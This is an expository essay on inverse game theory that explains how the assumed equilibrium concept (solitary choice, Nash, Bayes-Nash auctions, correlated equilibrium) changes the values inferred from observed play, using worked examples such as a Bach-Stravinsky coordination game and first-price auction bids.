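# Which Equilibrium Assumption to Make When Inferring Human Values from Strategic Interaction

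## What can be read from choices in a game

Inverse game theory is the study of how to infer what people value from how they act among others. Ordinary game theory does the reverse, predicting what people will do from what they want. In inverse game theory, an analyst watches drivers choose routes, firms set prices or bidders compete in an auction, and asks what the outcomes must be worth to them for their behaviour to make sense. Knowing what people want can help an auctioneer write better rules or a traffic engineer predict what drivers will do when a road closes.

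People's choices in a game depend partly on what they expect others to do, and people do not always choose well. Whether two people behave alike therefore does not show whether they want the same things. To infer values from behaviour, the analyst needs a behavioural assumption about how values turn into actions. Different assumptions will generally yield different values from the same record of choices.

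### Games, beliefs and best responses

In *Models in Microeconomic Theory*, Osborne and Rubinstein (2023) define a strategic game as a set of players, a set of actions for each player, and each player's preferences over combinations of everyone's actions. Unlike in a solitary choice, what a player gets also depends on what the others do. A payoff function represents the players' preferences as numbers, which economists also call utilities and machine-learning researchers call rewards. The word "value" covers all three terms.

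In one of the textbook's examples, two people choose between a Bach concert and a Stravinsky concert. They want to go together but prefer different composers. Suppose Ann and Bob face this choice every week, and each goes to concert A or concert B without talking to the other beforehand. In each cell of the table, Ann's value comes first and Bob's second.

| | Bob at A | Bob at B |
|---|---|---|
| Ann at A | x, 2 | 0, 0 |
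| Ann at B | 0, 0 | 1, 3 |

An analyst knows every number here except x, the value to Ann of being at A with Bob. Over many weeks Ann goes to A 60% of the time and Bob goes to A 25% of the time. The task is to infer x.

The percentages are mixed strategies, which are probability distributions over a player's actions. Ann's puts 0.6 on A and 0.4 on B. Ann may be choosing at random with these probabilities. Osborne and Rubinstein instead read them as population shares, so that 60% of the people who might be in Ann's place always choose A and 40% always choose B. Either way, a player is uncertain about what the other player will do, and the usual way to handle this is expected value, which weights the value of each outcome by its probability.

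The best action in a game generally depends on what the others do, so a player has to form a belief about them (Osborne, 2002, *Nash Equilibrium*). Ann's belief is the probability q that she assigns to Bob going to A. Going to A is then worth qx to her on average, and going to B is worth 1 − q. A best response is an action with the highest expected value given the player's belief, so A is Ann's best response when qx is at least 1 − q. If she thinks Bob is equally likely to be at either concert, she should go to A whenever x is above 1. If she is 90% sure he will be at A, x only has to be above about 0.11. If she thinks there is only a 10% chance, x has to be above 9.

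When x is known, the forward problem is to predict what Ann and Bob will do. The inverse problem is to infer x from the 60% and the 25%. Kuleshov and Schrijvers (2016), in *Inverse Game Theory*, remark that the inverse problem arises just as naturally, but researchers have paid it far less attention. Applied work usually has more than one unknown. In *Inverse Learning in 2×2 Games* (2026), for instance, each player's value is a weighted sum of known features of the outcome, such as risk or discomfort, and the task is to find the weights. Ann's case has only one unknown, which makes it easy to see where each answer comes from.

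### Values, beliefs and decision rules

According to the textbook chapter *Rationality, Preferences, and Utility Theory*, economists treat choice as the result of physical constraints, beliefs and preferences. The constraints are usually visible, such as the two concerts Ann can choose between. Her beliefs, values and decision rule are not, and her observed choice depends on all three together. Her decision rule is how she gets from beliefs and values to an action. She might always take the best response, usually take it, or follow a habit.

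Philosophers have long used this point against the idea that preferences are just patterns of choice. Beck (2024), in *The Specter of Revealed Preference Theory*, repeats an example in which Sam eats a spoonful of wasabi, having mistaken it for avocado cream. Anyone who concludes that Sam likes wasabi by the spoonful will predict Sam's later food choices badly. Games make the problem worse because it is much harder to be right about other people's behaviour than about what food is in front of you. Hausman (2000), in *Revealed preference, belief, and game theory*, argues that games show most vividly why economists must refer to subjective states.

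The economist Charles Manski worked out how far the confusion can go. Manski (2004), in *Measuring Expectations*, takes the ultimatum game, in which a proposer offers a responder part of a sum of money. If the responder accepts, they split the money as proposed; if not, both get nothing. Proposers in experiments often offer half, and experimenters have taken this as evidence of a widespread taste for fairness. Manski imagines proposers with two kinds of values. Some care only about their own money, while others care about the product of the two payoffs, which is a strong form of fairness. Each kind may hold any of three beliefs about how the chance of acceptance rises with the offer. For a sum of $12, these are the offers that maximise expected value:

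| Proposer cares about | Acceptance rises from 50% at $0 to 100% at $6 | From 0% at $0 to 100% at $6 | From 0% at $0 to 100% at $12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own money | $3 | $6 | $6 |
| Product of both payoffs | $6 | $6 | $8 |

The selfish proposer in the last column, for example, keeps 12 − c dollars with probability c/12, so the expected payoff is largest at c = 6. Four of the six types offer an even split, two of them selfish and two fair. An analyst who sees a $6 offer learns that the proposer is one of those four, but learns nothing about whether the proposer is selfish or fair. Even the $3 offer indicates selfishness only because the list of possible beliefs is so short.

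A researcher who makes a wrong assumption about people's beliefs can also miss a value that they actually hold. Suppose young people deciding whether to stay in education ignore their own ability when they estimate what schooling will earn them. Manski showed that a researcher who assumes they take it into account may conclude that they do not care about earnings at all. The survey *Dynamic Games in Empirical Industrial Organization* (2021) describes a study that estimated beliefs and payoffs together and found significant evidence of biased beliefs at Burger King. Assuming unbiased beliefs when analyzing the same data made the estimated effect of competition substantially too small.

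The decision rule is another source of confusion. In the traveler's dilemma, another of Osborne and Rubinstein's examples, two people each name a whole number of dollars from 180 to 300. Both receive the lower number, and if the numbers differ, the person who named the higher one pays the other $5. Of some 21,000 game theory students who answered the question, 43% named 300. For someone who cares only about dollars, 300 is never a best response, because whatever they believe the other person will do, some lower number has a higher expected payoff. So either these students cared about something else, or they were not choosing best responses. Osborne and Rubinstein suggest the former, since many people dislike gaining a few dollars at another's expense. That is plausible, but the students might also have named 300 because they had not thought the game through.

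An analyst who knows nothing about a person's beliefs can learn nothing from her choices, according to a theorem in Zambrano (2004), *Testable implications of subjective expected utility theory*, because any sequence of actions is consistent with maximising expected value. An example shows the idea of the proof. Suppose a person values carrying an umbrella in the rain and leaving it at home in the sun. If we assume that she expected rain with probability 3/4 on each day she carried it, and sun with the same probability on each day she left it, then any record of her umbrella-carrying looks rational, whatever the weather was.

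The same trick works on Ann. Suppose x is 0.1, so she hardly cares for A even in company. On evenings when she goes to A, suppose she was 95% sure of finding Bob there, which makes A worth 0.095 to her and B only 0.05. On evenings when she goes to B, suppose she thought Bob equally likely to be at either place. Her whole record then fits x = 0.1, and with suitable beliefs it fits every other positive x just as well. Zambrano offers the theorem as an extreme benchmark, and knowing how beliefs form removes much of the freedom to choose them to fit the record. For example, an analyst who knew that the umbrella carrier learns from the long-run frequency of rain could no longer invent a new forecast for each day. Unrestricted decision rules are no easier to deal with than unrestricted beliefs, and there are general impossibility results on separating values from irrationality.

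### Zero values, units and constants

Some ambiguities remain even when the analyst knows the beliefs and the decision rule. The simplest is that values of zero fit any behaviour. If every outcome were worth 0 to Ann, A and B would always tie, and any percentage of evenings at A would be a best response. Waugh, Ziebart and Bagnell (2018) note in *Computational Rationalization* that a reward of zero everywhere makes all behaviour appear rational, and Barbara, Poiani and colleagues (2026) make the same point about games in *Optimal Rates for Feasible Payoff Set Estimation in Games*. Kuleshov and Schrijvers exclude this solution by requiring the unknown values to add up to 1. This condition still allows values that are all equal and positive, which produce the same universal tie in some of the games they study, so an analyst may need a further criterion to choose among the solutions. Barbara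 and colleagues instead estimate the entire set of payoffs that fit the observed play and leave the choice to those who use the set.

The units of a player's values and the constants added to them are arbitrary as well. Multiplying all of Ann's values by 5 changes none of her best responses. Adding 10 to her value in every outcome where Bob goes to A doesn't change them either, because she then gets the extra 10 wherever she goes. In general, a player's best responses stay the same if each value u is replaced with αu + c, where α is any positive number and c may differ from one action of the other player to the next. *Game Transformations That Preserve Nash Equilibria or Best Response Sets* (Tewolde, 2021) proves that among transformations that work on each value separately, these are the only ones that leave best responses unchanged in every game.

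This explains why the table has only one unknown for Ann. She has four outcomes and so four values. The analyst may shift the two in the "Bob at A" column until being apart is worth 0, do the same in the "Bob at B" column, and then choose the unit so that meeting at B is worth 1 (provided that Ann does want to join Bob when he is at B). Three of the four numbers are conventions. The fourth has a definite meaning:

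x = (Ann's gain from joining Bob when he is at A) / (her gain from joining him when he is at B).

We can't infer from the ratio whether Ann is happier on the evenings when Bob picks A. Her best responses don't reveal this, because she has no control over where he goes.

### Reading Ann's choices without Bob

The simplest way to get a number for x is to treat Ann as if she were choosing alone. She likes A to the extent x and B to the extent 1, and she tends to go where she likes it better. She cannot always do so, or she would never be seen at both concerts, so the decision rule needs some noise. A standard choice is the logit rule, under which the probability of an action rises smoothly with its value:

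P(A) = e^(λx) / (e^(λx) + e^(λ)).

The number λ is the precision. At λ = 0 Ann picks at random, and as λ grows she picks the better option ever more reliably. Dividing P(A) by P(B) and taking logarithms gives

ln(P(A)/P(B)) = λ(x − 1).

With precision 1 and the observed 60%, this becomes ln(0.6/0.4) = x − 1. The left side is about 0.41, so x is about 1.41. On this reading, Ann has a mild taste for A.

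Even here, the estimate of x depends on the assumed precision λ, because Ann's choices fix only the product of λ and x − 1. A precision of 2 would give x ≈ 1.20, and a precision of one half would give x ≈ 1.81. The value of meeting at B has already set the unit, so λ = 1 is an assumption about how carefully Ann chooses rather than a choice of unit.

A worse problem is that the calculation leaves out Bob's 25%. The answer would be 1.41 whether Bob went to A every week or never, even though Ann would get nothing from A if he never went there, however large x was. The reading compares x with 1 as though Ann could choose either, but she can get x only in weeks when Bob is at A and 1 only in weeks when he is at B. The comparison also breaks down because adding 10 to Ann's values whenever Bob is at A changes none of her best responses, yet makes her seem strongly drawn to A under this reading.

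The essay *Bach or Stravinsky?* describes a person who prefers Bach but would rather hear Stravinsky with a friend than Bach alone. An observer who saw that person at the Stravinsky concert every week would wrongly infer a preference for Stravinsky. Waugh and colleagues likewise argue that single-agent methods are inadequate for strategic behaviour, because a player cannot just maximise her own reward but has to work out how the others may act.

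The solitary reading might fit some people. *Non-strategic Econometrics (for Initial Play)* (2022) infers preferences from players who respond to their own values without reasoning about anyone else, which fairly describes some people playing a game for the first time. It is much less likely to describe Ann, who has had many weeks to notice where Bob goes. If she has noticed, her 60% reflects what she expects of him as well as what she likes, so an analyst who wants to infer x has to specify what Ann expects.

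## Assuming Nash equilibrium

The usual assumption is that Ann expects what Bob in fact does. It is one half of the idea of a Nash equilibrium, a set of independent strategies, one per player, in which each strategy is a best response to the others. In symbols, the strategies s* form a Nash equilibrium if, for every player i and every alternative strategy s_i,

u_i(s_i*, s_−i*) ≥ u_i(s_i, s_−i*),

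where u_i is player i's expected value and s_−i* stands for everyone else's strategies. No player can gain by changing strategy alone.

The definition assumes optimal choice, meaning that each player best responds to their beliefs about the others, and correct beliefs, meaning that those beliefs are true. Either can fail while the other holds. In *Epistemic Conditions for Nash Equilibrium*, Aumann and Brandenburger (1995) begin by observing that if all players are rational, know their own payoffs and know the others' strategies, their choices form a Nash equilibrium. The players need not know what the others want, or even that the others are rational.

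Mixed strategies require players to know more. In Aumann and Brandenburger's main results nobody randomises, and Ann's 60% describes Bob's uncertainty about where she will go. Two players' beliefs about each other form a Nash equilibrium if each knows the game, that the other is rational and what the other believes. With three or more players, the theorem also requires that they started from the same prior probabilities and that their beliefs are common knowledge (everyone knows them, everyone knows that everyone knows them, and so on). These conditions are sufficient but not necessary, since people can also reach an equilibrium by accident.

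Assuming that players have correct beliefs is convenient for inferring their values, because the analyst can replace those beliefs, which can't be observed, with the observed frequencies of actions.

### Ann's value from Bob's choices

If Ann's belief is correct, she assigns probability 0.25 to finding Bob at A. Going to A is then worth 0.25x to her and going to B is worth 0.75. She goes to both, and she only ever takes a best response, so neither can be better than the other:

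0.25x = 0.75, and therefore x = 3.

Ann would go to A every week if x were 3.1 and to B every week if it were 2.9. Treating her as if she chose alone gave 1.41 from the same record, less than half as much.

Ann's own 60% hardly enters the calculation of x. Since x = (1 − q)/q, where q is Bob's frequency at A, any percentage for Ann strictly between 0 and 100 would have given the same answer. Her 60% instead tests the equilibrium assumption, because the analyst already knows Bob's values. If Ann goes to A with frequency p, going to A is worth 2p to Bob and going to B is worth 3(1 − p). These are equal when p is 0.6, so the record is consistent with Nash equilibrium. Had Ann gone to A 80% of the time, Bob should never have gone to B, and no value of x would have made the record fit a Nash equilibrium. If Bob's values were also unknown, the assumption could not be tested this way, because some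 pair of positive values fits any two percentages strictly between 0 and 100.

Game theorists know well that a player's probabilities in a mixed equilibrium depend on the other player's payoffs. *An Answer for the Self-test on Mixed Strategies* (Rasmusen, 1996) works through a tennis example in which the receiver's equilibrium probability is 0.4. Changing one of the receiver's own payoffs to 90 leaves it at 0.4, because the probability depends only on the server's payoffs. Likewise, if x doubled from 3 to 6, Ann would still go to A 60% of the time in the mixed equilibrium. Bob goes to A less often the more Ann likes it, so his share would fall from 25% to about 14%.

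Small changes of mood could explain why Ann settles on 60% even though any other percentage would serve her equally well. If she leans slightly towards A in some weeks and slightly towards B in others, she has a definite best choice every week, but Bob cannot see her mood and can only put the odds at 60%.

The estimate of x is sensitive to errors in Bob's frequency. After 100 weeks, a 95% confidence interval for a frequency of 25% runs from about 17% to 33%, which puts x anywhere from 2 to 5. The estimate is just as sensitive to errors in Ann's belief about that frequency. If she always chooses optimally but thinks Bob goes to A 40% of the time, her indifference means 0.4x = 0.6, so x is only 1.5.

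### Values from sealed bids

Ann and Bob know each other's tastes, but competitors in a market often don't. Bayes-Nash equilibrium extends the definition to players with private information, such as what an object is worth to them. A strategy is then a rule that gives an action for each piece of private information the player might have. In a Bayes-Nash equilibrium, every player's rule maximises their expected value whatever they know, given correct beliefs about how the others' information is distributed and what rules the others follow.

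Economists use this assumption to infer bidders' values from their bids in first-price sealed-bid auctions. Suppose N bidders want one object. Each knows their own value v for it, and the values are independent draws from the same distribution. Everyone submits one bid in secret, and the highest bidder wins and pays that bid. A bidder who bid their full value would make no profit, so bidders bid less, and the analyst has to work out how much less.

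Let G(b) be the probability that any one rival bids below b, and let g(b) be its density, the rate at which G rises at b. A bid of b beats all N − 1 rivals with probability G(b)^(N−1), so a bidder who cares only about expected money maximises

(v − b) G(b)^(N−1).

Raising the bid slightly makes winning more likely but also makes it more expensive. At the best bid the two effects balance:

(v − b)(N − 1) G(b)^(N−2) g(b) = G(b)^(N−1).

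Dividing both sides by (N − 1) G(b)^(N−2) g(b) and adding b gives

v = b + G(b) / [(N − 1) g(b)].

Everything on the right can be estimated from past bids. *Optimal Nonparametric Estimation of First-price Auctions* (Guerre, Perrigne and Vuong, 2000) showed that the bids and the number of bidders are enough to identify the distribution of values, with no assumption about its shape. The method estimates G and g, uses them to turn each bid into a value, and then estimates the distribution of those values. *Empirical Models of Auctions* (Athey and Haile, 2006) explains why this was a breakthrough. Earlier researchers had to work with the equilibrium bidding rule, which depends on the unknown distribution of values. But each bidder is only responding to a distribution of rival bids, and the analyst can observe that distribution directly, just as Bob's 25% could be counted.

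Suppose values are spread evenly between $0 and $100 and there are three bidders. If two of them bid two-thirds of their values, the third wins with a probability proportional to b² and maximises (v − b)b², which also leads to a bid of two-thirds of v. Bids are therefore spread evenly between $0 and $66.67. At a bid of $40, G is 0.6 and g is 0.015 per dollar, so G/g is $40 and

v = 40 + 40/2 = $60.

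With six bidders, everyone bids five-sixths of their value. G/g at $40 is again $40, but now v = 40 + 40/5 = $48. The same bid implies a lower value when there is more competition, because competition makes people bid closer to their values.

Bidders don't need to solve the complicated differential equation that determines the equilibrium bidding rule if they have a good sense of how their chance of winning rises with their bid, and experience could teach them that. This weakens a common objection, which Bajari and Hortacsu (2003) acknowledge in *Are Structural Estimates of Auction Models Reasonable?*, that no real bidder solves the equation. Bajari and Hortacsu also estimate a model that still assumes bidders choose optimally but no longer assumes their beliefs are correct. Its bidders estimate G from the earlier bids they have seen, and their estimate replaces the true G in the formula.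 The analyst then has to reconstruct what each bidder had seen at the time.

The formula also depends on assumptions unrelated to equilibrium, such as bidders' attitudes to risk. Bidders who dislike risk bid higher to improve their chances of winning. One standard model assumes that a profit of y dollars is worth y^θ to the bidder, with θ between 0 and 1. For a given bid, this multiplies the gap between value and bid by θ. With θ = 1/2, the $40 bid among three bidders implies a value of $50 instead of $60.

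Bidders for an oil lease may each have a separate estimate of the same underground reserves, so one bidder's information bears on what the lease is worth to all of them. Athey and Haile also point out that any set of bids from such an auction fits equally well with a model in which each bidder has a private value. Another problem arises when bidders can see something about the object that the analyst can't. If the data mix good timber tracts with poor ones, no bidder actually faced the pooled distribution of bids.

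### Many payoffs for one equilibrium

Nash equilibrium gave an equation for x because Ann mixed, but it gives only inequalities when people always do the same thing. Suppose Ann and Bob went to B together every week. Ann gets 1 and would get 0 by going to A alone, so she is best responding. Neither payoff depends on x, since she doesn't meet Bob at A in either case, so every x fits the record, even a negative one.

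Freihaut and Ramponi (2024), in *On Feasible Rewards in Multi-Agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, study the set of all payoffs that fit an observed equilibrium, known as the feasible set. Their example is the stag hunt, in which two hunters can cooperate to catch a stag or each settle for a hare. Hunting the stag together is an equilibrium, and so is hunting hares separately. An analyst who sees only stag hunting learns that neither hunter would gain by switching to hare alone, and nothing about the other payoffs. Both of these tables fit, with player 1's payoff first:

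| | Stag | Hare |
|---|---|---|
| Stag | 2, 2 | 0, 0 |
| Hare | 0, 0 | −1, −1 |

| | Stag | Hare |
|---|---|---|
| Stag | 2, 2 | −1, 2 |
| Hare | 2, −1 | −10, −10 |

In the first table, stag is always the better choice, so both players hunting hare is no longer an equilibrium. The second table has new equilibria in which one player hunts stag and the other hunts hare. An analyst who picked either table could explain all the behavior observed so far and still badly mispredict what the hunters would do if circumstances changed.

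A game can also have several equilibria under the true payoffs. With x = 3, Ann and Bob have three: always meeting at A, always meeting at B, and mixing at 60% and 25%. This can lead to wrong inferences when data come from several pairs of people. Suppose half the pairs always meet at A and half always meet at B. Someone who looked only at the overall percentages would see 50% for each player and infer x = 1, although any x of at least 0 is consistent with how the pairs behave.

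The mixed equilibrium is also poor for Ann and Bob. They meet in only 45% of weeks, and on average Ann gets 0.75 and Bob gets 1.2. Meeting every week at B would give them 1 and 3, and at A, 3 and 2. Assuming Nash equilibrium does not rule out that they play the mixed equilibrium, but it would be odd if two people with many weeks of practice had not found something better.

Rare actions create a further difficulty. Suppose Bob instead goes to A half the time. If Ann always goes to A, then x is at least 1. If she goes to B even once in 10,000 weeks, exact equilibrium requires her to be indifferent, so x is exactly 1. The analyst would need about 30,000 weeks of data to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one such visit. Barbara and colleagues proved that, in general, the amount of data needed to estimate the feasible set grows without limit as the probability of the rare action approaches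 zero.

One remedy they analyse is to assume that every action people ever take has at least some minimum probability. Another is to assume only an approximate equilibrium, in which no player could gain more than a small amount α by switching. Rare mistakes then reduce a player's average payoff too little to matter. With α = 0.05, Ann's one visit in 10,000 weeks is consistent with any x from 0.9 to about 1,000, which is close to the answer if she never goes to B. In the original example, the same α widens x = 3 to a range from 2.67 to 3.5. Barbara and colleagues count how often each player takes each action and return every payoff table for which those frequencies are an approximate equilibrium. They proved that, when high precision is required, no method needs substantially less data in the worst case. The data required grow in proportion to 1/α, so halving α doubles them.

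*Data-Driven Behaviour Estimation in Parametric Games* (Maddux, Pagan and colleagues, 2022) also returns a set of values, but it determines the tolerance from the data. The method finds the values that minimize the largest departure from rationality. It also works on sequences of actions that have not converged, by assuming that each player's next action is roughly an improvement on the last. The paper applies the method to advertising spending by Coca-Cola and Pepsi.

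Some applications need a single answer. *Inverse Game Theory: An Incenter-Based Approach* (Cui, Yu et al., 2025) chooses the point of the feasible set furthest from its boundary, measured by angle. This is sensible when the data are noisy, because errors shift the boundary and a central point is the least likely to end up outside, but it gives no reason to think that people's values lie near the middle. If no values fit exactly because the players fall short of best responses, a variant of the method looks for values that violate the equilibrium conditions as little as possible.

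Goktas, Greenwald and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Inverse Multiagent Learning*, search for payoffs using an algorithm with two competing parts. One part adjusts the payoffs to make the observed behaviour look rational, while the other looks for changes of strategy that would have earned the players more. For a large class of games, the algorithm finds suitable payoffs in a reasonable (polynomial) amount of computing time, even when finding an equilibrium from known payoffs is hard. The method forecast Spanish electricity prices better than ARIMA, a standard statistical technique. This is only weak evidence that the inferred payoffs are correct, and Goktas and colleagues note that identifying the true ones is generally impossible.

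More data narrow the set only if they show people in different circumstances. Liu and Lin (2026), in *What Variation Identifies Payoffs in a Dynamic Game?*, consider firms whose actions today affect the market tomorrow. While a rival's behaviour stays the same, a firm's choices reveal only an average of its payoffs over what the rival might do. In their simplest case, with two market conditions and two actions for each firm, the analyst can identify the firm's payoffs only if the data show it facing at least three patterns of rival behaviour and the market responding to the firms' actions in at least two ways.

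Even then, the estimates can be useless if the patterns are too alike. In Liu and Lin's data on American and Southwest Airlines, Southwest was active in 95.4% of 2,204 route-quarters, so there was little variation to learn from. Of the rival's effects that the data could identify, even the best measured had an interval about six times as wide as the range of observed behaviour. Narrowing that interval to the width of the range would take roughly 35 times as much information.

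### Experience, stakes and first encounters

One advantage of assuming Nash equilibrium is that there are no parameters to tune. Treating Ann as if she were choosing alone gave a different x for every assumed precision, whereas assuming Nash equilibrium gives x = 3. We can also sometimes see from the data that the assumption is wrong, as we would have if Ann had gone to A 80% of the time.

Assuming Nash equilibrium is most plausible when people know the game well and have a lot to lose. Athey and Haile describe a study of oil lease auctions by Hendricks, Pinkse and Porter. The winner of such an auction tends to be whoever overestimated the oil the most, and a careful bidder allows for this by bidding less. The study found that the oil companies' bids did allow for it. In football, according to the encyclopedia article *Matching pennies*, the choices of penalty kickers and goalkeepers do not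 differ significantly from a Nash equilibrium. Laboratory bidders have less experience and less at stake, but a version of the auction method still recovered their values fairly well.

The assumption is much harder to defend when people are new to a game. Wolff (2023), in *Heuristic Centered-Belief Players*, notes that behaviour often diverges from Nash equilibrium, particularly among inexperienced players. There is also no compelling argument that reasoning alone would lead them to equilibrium. The survey *Rationality and knowledge in game theory* concludes that attempts to justify Nash equilibrium by what players know about each other are unsatisfactory, partly because they assume that players share a common prior.

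Goeree and Holt's experiments in *Ten Little Treasures of Game Theory and Ten Intuitive Contradictions* are an especially serious problem for anyone who infers values by assuming Nash equilibrium. Goeree and Holt had people play a series of two-person games once each. For every game, they found a version in which behaviour matched the Nash prediction well. When they then changed a payoff without changing the prediction, behaviour often changed dramatically.

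The same thing happens in matching pennies, where one player wins if both choose the same side of a coin and the other wins if they differ. In the mixed equilibrium, raising one player's prize for a particular outcome should change only the other player's choices. But *Revisiting the Asymmetric Matching Pennies Contradiction in China* (2023) describes it as well established that people respond strongly to the size of their own payoffs. If Ann does too, a higher x would make her go to A more often, so her 60% would be evidence of her own value. The Nash calculation would ignore that evidence and infer her value from Bob's 25% alone.

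## Assuming correlated equilibrium or learning without regret

The Nash calculation used Ann's 60% and Bob's 25% separately, on the assumption that the two choose independently. If they do, Ann's being at A on a given evening makes it no more likely that Bob is there. But people who deal with each other often coordinate, because they obey the same road signs, read the same news and remember what happened last time. An analyst with a week-by-week record can check whether Ann's and Bob's choices are correlated, and can use this information by assuming correlated equilibrium instead.

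### Acting on a shared signal

Suppose two drivers approach a crossing from different directions. Each wants to go first, and the worst outcome is that both go. If they choose independently, they will sometimes crash unless one of them always gives way. A traffic light solves the problem by showing green to one driver and red to the other. Each driver knows which color the other sees, so if the other follows the light, the best response is to follow it too, even without police to enforce it.

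A correlated equilibrium, which Robert Aumann introduced in 1974, is a probability distribution over combinations of actions with the same property. Imagine a device that draws a combination and tells each player only their own part. The distribution is a correlated equilibrium if no player can gain by ignoring the device while the others follow it. In symbols, for every player i and every pair of actions a_i and a_i′,

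Σ p(a_i, a_−i) u_i(a_i, a_−i) ≥ Σ p(a_i, a_−i) u_i(a_i′, a_−i),

where both sums run over everything the others might do. The left side counts what the player gets from following the recommendation a_i, and the right side what they would get from doing a_i′ instead. A Nash equilibrium is the special case in which the device draws each player's action independently, so that a recommendation carries no news about the others.

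The players don't need an actual device. Aumann (1987), in *Correlated Equilibrium as an Expression of Bayesian Rationality*, proved that their actions form a correlated equilibrium if they started from the same prior probabilities and it is common knowledge that they all maximise expected value. What each player knows serves as the signal. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Common Knowledge* explains that without the common prior, the equilibrium may only be subjective, meaning that the players may disagree about how likely each combination of actions is. An analyst then couldn't use the observed frequencies as a stand-in for Ann's beliefs. Correlated equilibrium therefore doesn't require people to choose independently, but inferring values from it still requires their beliefs to be correct.

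### Ann's value from the joint record

Here are two records that an analyst might have of Ann and Bob's evenings:

| | Independent play | Correlated play |
|---|---|---|
| Both at A | 15% | 20% |
| Only Ann at A | 45% | 40% |
| Only Bob at A | 10% | 5% |
| Both at B | 30% | 35% |

In both records Ann goes to A 60% of the time and Bob 25%. Meeting at A is worth x to Ann, meeting at B is worth 1, and being apart is worth 0. Correlated equilibrium requires that she would not have done better by going to B on the evenings when she chose A, or by going to A on the evenings when she chose B. With independent play, the two conditions are

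0.15x ≥ 0.45, so x ≥ 3,

0.30 ≥ 0.10x, so x ≤ 3.

Together they force x = 3, which is the Nash answer. With correlated play they become

0.20x ≥ 0.40, so x ≥ 2,

0.35 ≥ 0.05x, so x ≤ 7.

Any x from 2 to 7 fits. Bob's known values have to fit as well. When he goes to A he gets 2 × 0.20 = 0.40, and he would have got 3 × 0.05 = 0.15 from B. When he goes to B he gets 3 × 0.35 = 1.05, compared with 2 × 0.40 = 0.80 from A. Both of his conditions hold. (With independent play they hold exactly, at 0.30 against 0.30 and 0.90 against 0.90.)

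The range is wide because Ann is no longer indifferent. Bob is at A on a third of the evenings when she goes there, but on only an eighth of the evenings when she goes to B. If she knows this, she has a definite reason for each choice, and the analyst learns only that she expected each choice to be at least as good for her as the alternative.

The better two people coordinate, the less their choices reveal about their values. Suppose Ann and Bob toss a coin each week to decide whether to meet at A or B. If x is 3, Ann gets 2 and Bob gets 2.5 on average, compared with 0.75 and 1.2 in the mixed Nash equilibrium. But because they always meet, their choices are consistent with any x of at least 0.

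An analyst who knew only the two separate percentages would learn little more. If Bob went to A only on evenings when Ann did, both would be there 25% of the time and Ann would be there alone 35% of the time. That pattern requires x to be at least 1.4 and sets no upper limit. No other possible joint record allows a smaller x, so the percentages show only that x ≥ 1.4.

The assumption can still fail. If Ann and Bob missed each other more often than chance would predict, say with frequencies of 10%, 50%, 15% and 25%, x would have to be at least 5 and at most 1.67, so no value of x would make that record a correlated equilibrium.

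### Larger games and varied games

Each of Ann's conditions multiplies an unknown value by a known frequency, so the conditions are linear in the values. This holds for any number of players and actions. The analyst can therefore use linear programming, a standard technique for finding the best point that satisfies a set of linear inequalities, to find values that fit.

The difficulty is the number of inequalities and unknowns. Twenty drivers who each choose between two roads can produce over a million combinations of routes, and each driver could value every combination differently. In practice, a driver's delay depends on how many others are on the same road, which leaves only 40 unknowns. Kuleshov and Schrijvers proved that for most of the compactly described games in the literature, including this kind, a computer can find suitable values in polynomial time. Here too, finding values that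 fit an equilibrium can be easier than computing an equilibrium from known values. The analyst has to know the structure of the game, such as which players affect which others. If the structure is also unknown, the problem is NP-hard, so there is probably no efficient general method.

Kuleshov and Schrijvers also allow the analyst to combine inequalities from several games with the same players, for instance from days when different roads are closed. Suppose that next season better seats at B raise Ann's value of meeting there from 1 to 2, and the four frequencies become 25%, 30%, 15% and 30%. Her conditions are now 0.25x ≥ 0.60 and 0.60 ≥ 0.15x, which narrow the range for x from between 2 and 7 to between 2.4 and 4. But the analyst must know how much the better seats are worth to Ann and assume that nothing else about her values has changed.

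Payoffs usually change a little between observations. *Efficiently characterizing games consistent with perturbed equilibrium observations* (2016) considers an analyst who sees correlated equilibria of several slightly different versions of one game. The analyst knows only that each payoff is within some amount δ of its value in the underlying game. The paper gives an efficient way to compute the diameter of the set of games consistent with the observations, which is the largest difference in any one payoff between two games in the set. If the diameter is large, no method can determine the payoffs precisely from these observations.

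Behaviour alone doesn't bound the diameter, because a game in which every outcome is worth the same always fits. Knowing what the players earned on average can help, for example from firms' quarterly revenue or drivers' time in traffic. Suppose each player has a payoff for each of m combinations of actions, and the analyst sees m equilibria along with the average payoffs. Let E be the matrix whose rows are the m observed distributions. If the rows are linearly independent, the best-fitting game misses each true payoff by at most

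2‖E⁻¹‖δ,

where ‖E⁻¹‖ is large when the observed distributions are nearly redundant. If each observation shows the players always choosing a different combination, ‖E⁻¹‖ is 1 and the error is at most 2δ. If the players behave almost identically in every version, the error can be many times δ.

### Predicting behaviour without settling on values

For analysts who only want to predict what people will do, Waugh and colleagues developed a method that doesn't first choose one set of values from the many that fit. It requires the predicted behaviour to be at least as stable as the observed behaviour, meaning that for every possible set of values, the most any player could gain by deviating is no larger under the prediction than in the data.

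That is an infinite number of conditions, but it reduces to a finite number if values are weighted sums of known features, such as travel time and fuel. The analyst calculates how much each possible deviation, such as taking the highway instead of the back road, would change each feature on average. The changes under the predicted behaviour must equal some weighted average of the changes under the observed behaviour. The predictions that satisfy these linear conditions form a region with flat faces, which Waugh and colleagues call the inverse correlated equilibrium polytope.

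The observed frequencies are always in the polytope, usually along with infinitely many other distributions. Waugh and colleagues pick the one with the greatest entropy, −Σ p(a) ln p(a), which is the most spread-out distribution that meets the conditions. It has the form

p(a) ∝ exp(−Σ r_f(a)),

where r_f(a) is what a player would gain from deviation f if the outcome were a, and the sum runs over all deviations. Combinations that leave people wishing they had done something else are therefore unlikely. The weights used to calculate these gains can be interpreted as values, but the method fits separate weights for each deviation, so they don't give a single account of what a person wants.

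In a simulation with seven drivers and four routes, the method came close to its best accuracy after 16 observations. Counting how often each combination occurred took about 10,000 observations to do better.

Waugh and colleagues also applied the method to six mid-scale hotel chains in Texas, using 2,205 observations from 40 counties over 15 years. In each quarter, each chain could open a hotel in a county, close one or do nothing, which gives 729 possible combinations. Over 80% of the time all six chains did nothing, and less than 3% of the time more than one acted. Compared with a baseline that ignored the features of the counties, prediction error was 2.6% lower with ordinary logistic regression, 4.3% lower with a method that treated each chain as if it were choosing alone, and 6.3% lower with the new method.

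All three methods predicted about equally well whether any chain would act, so the new method's advantage came from predicting which chain would. This suggests that the chains take each other into account. The result is weaker evidence about their values, because the analysis treated the chains as identical apart from how many hotels they owned, and nobody knew what a hotel in a given county was worth to them.

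### From low regret to equilibrium

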